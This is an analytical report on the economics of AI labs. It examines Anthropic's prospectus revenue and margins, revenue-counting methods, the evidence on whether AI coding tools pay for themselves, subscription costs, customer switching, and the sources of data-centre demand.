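Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, so the drop from 144% to 47% would not be worrying by itself. But Anthropic also added fewer dollars of revenue in the third quarter than in the second. Price cuts explain a little under half of that difference. Anthropic estimated that the cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6 billion, or 52%, still a smaller dollar increase than in the second quarter.

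Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower growth on a series of models that users liked less than OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. To grow by 47% again, Anthropic would need fourth-quarter revenue of about $25 billion, an average annualised rate of nearly $100 billion. Sacra estimates that the annualised rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. At that rate, revenue for the whole quarter would be $20 billion, an increase of 18%.

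Growth of 47% in a quarter is still exceptionally fast, since four such quarters in a row would more than quadruple revenue. The slowdown is a problem mainly for investors who paid prices that assumed faster growth.

Most of the money comes from a small group of large customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September. These customers spend about $2.2 million each on average and account for 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supply the rest.

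### Counting partner sales in full or net

Labs also differ in what they count as revenue. Suppose a company pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $20. Anthropic could report $100 of revenue and a $20 cost (gross counting) or only the $80 it receives (net counting). Its profit is the same either way.

Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI has usually counted only its own share of such sales. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) later explained that this figure had been raised to match Anthropic's method. It was about $50 billion under OpenAI's usual method.

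Anthropic's $80 billion is therefore 60% more than OpenAI's revenue on the usual figures, but about 14% more if both labs count sales through partners in full. You and Bye's combined series has the same flaw, because it adds a gross figure for one lab to a net figure for the other. This distorts the growth rates less than the totals, as long as each lab keeps the same method and sells a steady share through partners. Menlo asks what customers pay, so its estimates should be closer to gross figures.

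### Beyond programmers

AI use has spread far beyond programmers, but much of it is light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it daily.

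Fewer companies have adopted agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that about 20% of organisations, and 31% of large ones, were expanding their use of coding agents. The share expanding their use of AI agents of any kind rose from 27% to 40% in a year among large organisations but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Most companies have therefore yet to adopt these tools widely, which leaves room for growth, though the flat figure for smaller firms suggests that growth may not extend to them.

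OpenAI said in June that analysts, marketers, bankers and other office workers made up about 20% of Codex users, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude Cowork, its agent for office tasks, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same point after its launch.

People who use Claude's business plan for work other than coding bring in much less money, though. They spend under $75 a month on average, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If each of them spent $75 a month, Anthropic would receive about $420 million a year, or half of one per cent of its annualised revenue.

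Coding's share of the labs' revenue can only be estimated. Menlo's figure of $24 billion for Claude Code and Codex is a little under a fifth of the two labs' combined annualised revenue of about $130 billion in the autumn. Some of the $10.1 billion that businesses pay independent toolmakers also reaches the labs, because the toolmakers buy the labs' models. If all of it did, coding's share would be about a quarter. The share could be higher still, because many companies write code with models they pay for by the token, and Menlo may not count those payments as spending on coding tools.

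Coding probably accounts for a larger share of Anthropic's revenue growth than of its total revenue. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's expansion. Anthropic would need about 17 million office workers paying $75 a month each to match TickerTrends' estimate of its Claude Code revenue in August.

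## Do AI coding tools save enough work to pay for themselves?

Companies will keep paying for AI coding tools if the tools save them more than they cost. Growth in spending isn't evidence of such savings, because companies also buy the tools to experiment or to keep up with rivals. Researchers have looked for the savings in programmers' work, company profits and national statistics, and have reached different conclusions.

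### How many hours cover the bill

Suppose a developer costs an employer $100 an hour, including overheads, and works 160 hours a month. Suppose also that tokens cost $5 per million, the lowest price for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model in a news report quoted by Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*. The tool breaks even when

H = (T × p)/w + R

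H is the number of hours the tool must save each month to pay for itself, T is the number of tokens used (in millions), p is the price per million tokens, w is the developer's hourly cost, and R is the extra time people spend checking and repairing the tool's work. At $5 per million, a developer who uses 100 million tokens a month spends $500. If the developer costs $100 an hour, the tool must save five hours, or about 3% of the working month. If checking adds four hours, it must save nine.

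| Tokens a month | Bill | Hours to save at $50 an hour | At $100 an hour | At $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $500 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 500 million | $2,500 | 50 | 25 | 17 |
| 1 billion | $5,000 | 100 | 50 | 33 |

The table leaves out the time people spend checking the tools' output. In an extreme case, according to the same news report, one Meta employee used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost more than $1.4 million. If an hour of work is worth $100, those tokens would have to save about 14,000 hours to cover their cost, which is a month's work for 88 people.

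Whether a tool pays for itself therefore depends heavily on how much people use it. At the companies Weave tracks, the bill per user has more than doubled, so each user must save more than twice as many hours to cover it.

### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

In the best-known experiment, the tools slowed programmers down. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Between February and June 2025 they completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's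 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours by hand would take 2 hours 23 minutes with AI, but the programmer would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes. Economists and machine-learning experts who were asked to predict the result expected savings of nearly 40%.

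Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, as a share of the total, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on work they knew well, where the AI had less to add. For that reason, Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

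The models in that trial are long out of date, so its 19% figure can't be applied to today's tools. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters, because much of the evidence for coding tools is self-reported. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% boost in late 2025, but they were judging their own speed with their employer's product.

### Why the repeat failed

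METR, the research group behind the trial, began a larger version in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both margins of error extend to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have saved no time in either group.

METR (2026) concluded that the experiment no longer gave a reliable answer, mainly because many programmers would not work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made programmers more selective.

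An experiment can miss a large saving if programmers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves nothing on eight of them and cuts each of the other two to one hour, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the programmer withholds those two tasks, the experiment measures no saving.

Timing the work had also become harder, because some programmers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

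The refusals are better evidence that programmers like the tools than that the tools save money. Some participants in the first trial found work with AI less tiring, even though it took longer. That benefits the programmers, but it doesn't cover what their employers pay for the tools.

### More output at large companies

Other researchers count what programmers deliver instead of timing their work. They usually count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that programmers submit for colleagues to check and merge into the product.

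In an early experiment, GitHub's own researchers asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished about 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the work it covers, though it came from a single two-hour exercise. The programmers thought they had gained only 35%, so people can underestimate the help they get as well as overestimate it.

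Larger experiments inside companies found smaller gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Copilot raised output by 26% on average across 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Most of the gain went to junior staff, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports gains of 12.9% to 21.8% in weekly pull requests at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. These estimates are imprecise, partly because many of the developers who received Copilot did not use it.

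The most useful evidence on agents comes from Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, had usage logs for tens of thousands of engineers. They studied engineers who started using either tool in the second week of January, and used data on engineers who never did to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without the tools. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more than that estimate, with a margin of error from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and the apparent gain disappeared.

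An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that disappeared within three months. At Microsoft the gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. The Microsoft engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% gain was on top of any gain from the older tools.

The same engineers also merged 15% more code in weeks when they used the tools on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used them on five or more, than in weeks when they didn't use them. This comparison is weaker evidence, because engineers may use an agent more in weeks when they happen to have easy jobs. The adopters also chose to use the tools, and Microsoft sells them.

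If the 24% is right and each extra pull request is worth as much as the others, the tools easily pay for themselves at ordinary levels of use. An engineer who produces 24% more in a 160-hour month does the equivalent of 38.4 extra hours of work. At $100 an hour, that is worth $3,840, enough to pay for about 770 million tokens. A gain of 7.5%, the bottom of Accenture's range, is worth $1,200, enough for 240 million tokens. Someone using several billion tokens a month would need gains far above any of these averages to break even.

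Spending more on a better model may not help. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports the finding in its title and notes that most field studies compare having AI with not having it. Such studies can justify buying a coding tool, but not the most expensive one.

### Why more code is not the same as more software

A pull request is only one step towards finished software. Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours of work, of which 30 go on writing code, 20 on review by colleagues and 50 on planning, testing and release. A tool that halves the writing time saves the programmer 15 hours. But in the 2025 trial, tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code for their expected size. If review time rose in proportion, colleagues would spend about nine more hours checking the code, leaving a net saving of only about six hours. Even a tool that wrote the code instantly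 could not save more than 30 hours unless it also sped up the other work.

The trials and the Microsoft study do not measure most of this. Becker and colleagues timed the developer who wrote each change but not the reviewer, and a count of merged pull requests leaves out hours worked.

Defects are even harder to measure, because they can take months to appear. The Next Web argues that AI lets companies ship code faster, but that bugs appear later and maintenance costs build up. A 16-week study would miss much of that, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked drawbacks such as more complicated code. The 2025 trial found pull requests of similar quality with and without AI, but its projects had unusually strict reviewers, so companies that check code less carefully may do worse.

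Some of the extra work also has little value. One Microsoft engineer used an agent to split a huge test project into five files, a change they would never have attempted before. If such a job would take eight hours by hand at $100 an hour, and nobody thought it worth the time, it was worth less than $800 to the company. It may still be worth doing for a few dollars in tokens, but it adds as much to a count of pull requests as an urgent repair does.

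Employees may use tokens for show. VibecodedThis reports in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that Amazon closed an internal ranking of token use after staff gamed it. Such use adds to the AI labs' revenue without saving the customer any work.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure productivity. Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the studies they reviewed for *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, while a single study typically used about five. They conclude that the tools can help but that no simple answer yet holds across settings.

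### Few companies see the savings in their profits

If AI coding tools still save work after their code has been reviewed and repaired, the savings should eventually increase operating profit. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June 2026, and 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025, which Silicon Canals puts at around 39%. Only 6% both credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant, and that share had not grown either.

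The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt the 80%. But the 37% is a poor measure of coding tools, because it covers AI of every kind, and most organisations were not yet using coding agents widely. Most companies also spend too little on programmers for savings on their pay to raise profits much. If a manufacturer with $100 million of operating profit employed 100 developers at $200,000 each, and coding tools saved 24% of that $20 million payroll, profit would rise by $4.8 million, or 4.8%. That is just short of the 5% that McKinsey's top group reported, even though the tools could have paid for themselves many times over.

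Companies may also use the tools to produce more software instead of cutting payroll. In the McKinsey survey, respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply chains, customer service and manufacturing. Software engineering was among the three areas where they most often reported higher revenue. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, for which they surveyed US executives for the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta and Richmond. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and the measured gains were smaller than the executives believed.

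Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. Counting only programmers' hours leaves out this saving. However, software sellers lose the sale, and the company has to maintain what it builds.

Profits could also stay flat while the tools work well. If every company in an industry can write software more cheaply, competition may force them to pass the saving on in lower prices. Each would still have to pay for the tools to keep up. Demand for the tools would then last even though their buyers' profits never rose, so the 37% is weaker evidence against coding tools than it first appears.

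### National productivity

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, raised the figure from a first estimate of 3.6%. Quarterly figures vary widely, and the second-quarter rate was only 2.1%. Productivity rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter.

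Productivity growth has also improved over the longer term, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has only returned to normal after a poor decade. It is still well below the pace of the 1995 to 2004 boom, which was about twice the rate of the 2010s, according to EIG (2026).

AI probably explains little of the improvement in productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that most of the pickup came from causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that generative AI has had only a small effect so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* goes further and argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively companies used their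 existing capacity.

Labour productivity can also rise just because companies buy more equipment for each worker. Total factor productivity measures how efficiently an economy turns labour and equipment together into output. Fortune (2026) reported in May that it has grown little since a surge after the pandemic.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), written in November, is slightly more positive. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, believes that AI is starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He finds the effect on demand much clearer. Data-centre building and the accompanying rise in share prices have raised US output by about 0.6%. That gain comes from spending by AI's builders and by richer shareholders, so it would exist even if AI had saved customers no time.

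National figures are too coarse to show whether coding tools pay for themselves. Furman's numbers imply a US economy of roughly $34 trillion a year. If the tools saved businesses three times the $34 billion they cost, all of it in the United States, the savings would be about $100 billion, or 0.3% of output. The Bureau's December revision changed measured productivity by about the same percentage. Neither weak national figures nor the strong third quarter is therefore good evidence about whether the tools are worth their cost.

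They matter more for the larger hopes behind AI share prices. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) noted that financial markets had reacted strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs showed few signs of a broad change.

The hopeful explanation for that gap is that productivity gains are delayed while companies reorganise their work around the new technology, as factories did with electricity. Among the 6% of McKinsey's respondents who reported the largest benefits, nearly three-quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned how some work is done, compared with a quarter of the rest. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said on 19 November that AI spending was already pushing up inflation, while productivity gains might come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

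Delay can also be used to excuse any disappointing result. If most companies only needed to reorganise to make large gains, the top group should grow as more of them do so. It was still 6% in 2026, even though the share of organisations using AI widely had risen from 38% to 44% over the previous year.

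## Would customers stay if prices rose or cheaper models improved?

A tool can save its users work and still sell for less than it costs to provide. If investors are covering the difference, part of today's revenue could disappear when they stop. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its customers, taken together, pay several times what it costs to run the models for them. The greater danger to its revenue is that a competitor could charge much less.

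### What a heavy coding user costs

Anthropic sells Claude by the token and by flat subscription. Sacra lists Opus 5.5, a model for demanding coding work, at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Individual subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, with limited use.

A coding agent reads far more than it writes, because it goes back over the existing code at each step. If it reads 95% of its tokens and writes 5%, the average price is 0.95 × $4 + 0.05 × $20, or $4.80 per million. Suppose that running the model costs Anthropic 15% of that price, roughly the share its accounts imply. Each million tokens then costs $0.72, and the monthly profit on a subscriber is

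Profit = S − 0.72 × T

S is the subscription fee and T is the number of tokens used, in millions.

| Tokens a month | Price if sold by the token | Cost to Anthropic | Profit on a $20 plan | Profit on a $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $96 | $14 | $6 | $186 |
| 100 million | $480 | $72 | −$52 | $128 |
| 500 million | $2,400 | $360 | −$340 | −$160 |
| 1 billion | $4,800 | $720 | −$700 | −$520 |

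The $200 plan loses money on anyone who uses more than about 280 million tokens. Real costs are lower when the model can reuse text it has already processed, and usage limits keep most subscribers out of the bottom rows. Light users also pay for heavy ones. Together, nine subscribers who use 100 million tokens each and one who uses a billion still bring in a $632 profit.

Raising the flat fee to fix the losses is risky, because light users would probably leave first and the remaining subscribers would cost more to serve on average. Limits and usage charges are safer for the seller. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), GitHub had moved Copilot to usage-based billing by June 2026, which shocked users who had never seen what heavy use cost. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that Anthropic's limits frustrated many customers,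 and expects firmer pricing now that the company answers to public shareholders.

In mid-2025, after Anthropic raised the price of some services Cursor depended on, Cursor cut its subscribers' allowances and introduced a $200 plan (DSHR's Blog, 2025). The critic Ed Zitron, whom the blog quotes, predicted that customers would cancel and Cursor's annualised revenue would fall. Menlo estimates that independent toolmakers as a group have since almost tripled their revenue. Cursor's customers accepted the higher prices, but Cursor itself looked for a cheaper supplier and reduced its dependence on Anthropic by building its own model, Composer 2.5, on one from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

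Subsidies are probably largest at the cheap end of the market. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) concludes that the lowest token prices are below the cost of serving customers and that private lenders fund the difference. If those lenders pulled back, some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals would have to raise their prices, which would help Anthropic keep its customers.

### How an 85% margin becomes a loss

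Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third went on serving customers and most of the rest on research, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the margin on running the models must have been above 80%. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at 85%, according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* (许), a Chinese summary of their discussion.

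At that margin, Anthropic spent $15 on running models for customers for every $100 of revenue. It spent $40 on other computing, mainly to develop new models, and $49 on wages and everything else. These costs came to $104, so the company made an operating loss of about $4.

A lab can't stop training and keep the 85%. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Training is therefore a recurring cost, and a lab that stopped would soon be selling older models after most of its customers' spending had moved to newer ones.

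The accounts for the third quarter show how quickly profit can move:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing costs | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

According to Tully, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges and share-based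 pay, the operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

The SemiAnalysis discussion also put Anthropic's incremental operating margin at 40%, meaning that each extra dollar of revenue adds 40 cents of profit. That matches the second quarter, when revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion. But the analysts were speaking on 27 October, before Anthropic published its third-quarter accounts, which showed revenue up by $5.4 billion and the operating result down by $1.5 billion. Without the donation charges, the operating result would have improved, but by less than nine cents per extra dollar of revenue.

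Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes it largely to computing costs, but $21.9 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are debts that holders can exchange for shares, so they became worth more when Anthropic's value rose. Accounting rules treat that rise as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

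Cash is a better guide to how much of customers' use investors are paying for. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that the lab had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money. Prices about 4% higher would have eliminated its operating loss for the nine months if no customer had bought less.

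The position will be harder to maintain as Anthropic's computing contracts come due. It must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of its largest infrastructure deals, by value, while its customers can cut their spending at any time.

### Losses compared with Amazon's and Uber's

In October, the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings calculated in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026) that Anthropic lost $1.76 and OpenAI $1.60 for each dollar of revenue in 2025. Defenders of the labs often compare them to Amazon and Uber, which lost money for years before becoming profitable, but the labs' losses per dollar of revenue were more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI lost about 75% as much in one year as Uber did in eight. Neither lab has a profitable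 older business to fund it, as Google's advertising funds Google's AI lab.

The ratio is out of date for Anthropic. The company lost $1.76 per dollar of revenue in a year when revenue was only $4.6 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, its operating loss was about four cents per dollar. The loss per dollar would be larger if Anthropic counted partner sales net, as OpenAI does, but the difference is far too small to explain the fall.

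According to its 2025 accounts, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Even if every customer had stayed, it would have had to charge 2.6 times as much to break even. Few customers would have accepted that, and OpenAI has lately been cutting prices.

American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) argues that investors built Uber up for a stock-market payday despite $33 billion of losses and no path to profit, and that the AI boom follows the same plan. The argument depends on whether losses grow as customers use the product more. Anthropic keeps most of what an extra customer pays, so its losses in 2025 came from developing models ahead of sales, a cost it can spread over more customers.

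### How easily customers can leave

An 85% margin helps a lab only while competitors can't undercut its prices. If a customer pays $100 and the model costs $15 to run, a firm with an equally good model and no training to pay for could charge $30 and still make money.

Furman thinks little would stop customers from moving. In a conversation that Krugman (2026) published as *bubbel trubbel*, he contrasts AI models with Google's search engine, which could win 90% of its market because almost everyone wanted the same one. He says that if a customer complains to Claude about high bills, it will suggest trying ChatGPT and provide a file to upload there, with instructions. He also says that as models improve, an older one is more often enough, and compares new models to cars that can do 1,000 miles an hour, which matter to racing drivers but not to most people.

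Furman had made a related case about prices in February, in an extract on the blog Marginal Revolution (*Jason Furman on AI contestability*, 2026). He argued that easy switching forces labs to pass their gains on to users. He noted that the standard $20 subscription has not gone up in three years, although the product is far better, and that the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40, or about 70% a year.

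Some large customers have already cut back. Goldbach (2026), a blogger, reported in June that Uber had capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee and that Microsoft had cancelled Claude Code subscriptions in favour of a cheaper in-house tool. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

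Uber's $1,500 monthly cap stops extreme use but doesn't affect ordinary use. At $4.80 per million tokens, it allows more than 300 million tokens, and a developer who costs $100 an hour would have to save 15 hours a month to justify spending that much.

Microsoft's decision is worse news for Anthropic. Microsoft already knew from its own researchers' 24% estimate that such tools were useful, and it apparently concluded that the cheaper one would provide most of the benefit. Few companies can do the same, though, because few have their own coding tool.

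The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that savings from AI fell well short of projections, yet most planned to spend more. To control their bills, these customers could still move routine work to cheaper models, which would reduce a lab's revenue.

Open-weight models make that easier. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run or adapt the model. Bernstein and Cummings report that AT&T, the US telephone company, has switched more of its work to open models. They describe these models as free for now, but the customer still pays for the computers that run them. US hosting firms such as Fireworks sell access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and keep none of the customer's data, which addresses a common objection to Chinese models.

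A lab can also drive customers away by competing with them. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product.

### What the retention figures can show

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers who were buying a year ago now spend, as a group, about nine times as much. SemiAnalysis puts the figure for the first quarter at 500%. Anthropic's total revenue was 12.3 times as high in the third quarter as a year earlier. If the 900% applied to all customers, people and companies already paying a year ago would account for nearly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue.

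The figure shows that customers who stayed spent much more, but many others could have left. Suppose ten customers each spent $100,000 a year ago. If five have since left and the other five now spend $1.8 million each, retention is still 900%. The figure also covers a year in which coding agents improved sharply and, for most of that time, few customers had a good reason to leave. A similar figure after a year of strong competition would be much better evidence of loyalty.

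Anthropic may lose some revenue by enforcing its own rules. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

Price changes offer another test, but a weak one so far. The cuts that cost Anthropic about $600 million in the third quarter were equivalent to lowering all its prices by about 3.4%. Use kept growing quickly after the cuts, but more slowly than before. OpenAI's price cuts may have had a clearer effect. In one week of August, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. But a cheap model can process many tokens and earn little, so the ranking doesn't show which model earned more.

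At an 85% margin, Anthropic would gain from a 10% price rise unless it lost more than about a tenth of its usage. No lab has published the figures needed to determine how many customers would leave.

### The case that customers will stay and pay

Those who expect revenue to last point to falling costs. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic's revenue from running models rose in a year from about $16 million to more than $60 million per megawatt of computing, because of better hardware, software and models. A lab whose costs fall that fast can cut prices and keep its margin, so customers may never face the price rise that critics expect.

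Lower prices can also increase sales. A job worth $5 to a company is worth doing if the tokens cost $2, but not if they cost $10. If a lab cuts prices by 20%, usage must grow by 25% to keep revenue level, and by about 31% to keep the same gross profit if its margin was 85% before the cut. Customers have room to buy more, since the Fortune 500 companies that buy from Anthropic spend less than 0.1% of their total costs on it, on average, according to SemiAnalysis.

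Customers may also be less free to move than Furman suggests. OpenRouter makes switching almost effortless, yet researchers at MIT FutureTech were surprised to find that older models often kept their users when newer ones arrived. Their paper, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, suggests that trying out a new model may take more work than it seems, or that developers have built their products around the old one. Companies that connect Claude to their files and write reusable instructions for it have similar reasons to stay. But many companies already use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them, which makes further switching easier.

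A blogger writing as Nicolas (2026) makes the most ambitious version of the argument in *The moat is moot*. He accepts that any given level of ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and that nobody can defend a high price for it, but argues that labs earn their money from the newest models and so only need to stay ahead. Anthropic's prices fit this. Fable 5.1, for long and difficult projects, costs two and a half times as much as Opus 5.5 and five times as much as the lighter Sonnet 5.5, and customers have moved most of their spending to recent models.

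The same willingness to pay for the best model makes revenue less secure for any one lab. Anthropic's slow third quarter is an example, if Mowshowitz is right that less popular models caused it. The SemiAnalysis panel disagreed about how OpenAI would fare without the strongest model. Some thought it would have to compete on price and accept lower margins, while others thought its sales force and long contracts would protect it. If customers switch to whichever model is best, the industry's revenue could last even though no single lab's is secure, and every lab would have to keep paying for training to hold its place.

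The value of a better model depends on how the customer works. Suppose a rival charges half as much as Opus 5.5. A developer who uses 100 million tokens a month would save $240 by switching, which equals 2.4 hours of work at $100 an hour. If the cheaper model needed three more hours of correction a month, the developer should stay with Opus. An agent that works alone for long periods uses many more tokens for each hour of human attention. At a billion tokens a month, switching saves $2,400, so the cheaper model is the better buy unless it adds more than 24 hours of correction. The heaviest users therefore have the most to gain from switching, and Anthropic gets about three-quarters of its revenue from large customers.

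## Where does the demand for data centres and networks come from?

Customers who use AI at work fund part of the demand for data centres. Investors fund another part by covering the losses of AI labs, and some of those investors also sell the labs chips or computing. A bank that buys Claude out of its own earnings can keep paying for as long as Claude is worth the money, but a lab that buys computing with new investment can continue only while investors keep funding it.

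The labs' accounts give a rough idea of how much of their spending customers cover. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and spent about $19 billion on computing, so its customers covered the computing bill. OpenAI's customers covered only about 40% of its spending in 2025, and the rest came from investors, lenders or savings.

Even Anthropic uses most of its computing for research rather than for running models for customers. Customers pay for that research through the price of tokens, but the labs decide how much of it to do, largely in response to their rivals. If competition between the labs eased, demand for research computing could shrink even while customers used AI as much as ever.

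### Tokens, cloud sales and internet traffic

Token counts are the most direct measure of use. Anthropic's usage charges came to about $13.4 billion in the third quarter. That would buy about 2.8 quadrillion tokens at $4.80 per million, the average calculated above for a coding agent. The true number is probably higher, because many customers use cheaper models.

Token use can grow without much more work getting done. An agent that takes 20 steps and rereads 100,000 tokens of code at each one processes two million tokens, even though the code hasn't grown. Revenue can also fall while token use rises. If a provider's token count triples in a year while its prices fall by 70%, its revenue drops by 10%.

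Cloud revenue avoids that problem because it is measured in money. But Amazon's cloud revenue, which grew 36.7% in the second quarter, includes sales to Anthropic. Anthropic's computing costs rose by $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters, and its suppliers probably recorded most of that as revenue growth. For example, if a cloud company's total sales rise from $100 to $136.70 while its sales to AI labs rise from $5 to $25, its sales to everyone else have grown by only about 18%.

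Internet traffic is a poor guide to AI demand. Website visits include those made by crawlers, which copy pages to train models or answer questions, and by agents that fetch pages for a user. If a chatbot opens 20 pages to answer a question that a person would have answered by opening two, visits rise tenfold with no extra user and perhaps no extra revenue.

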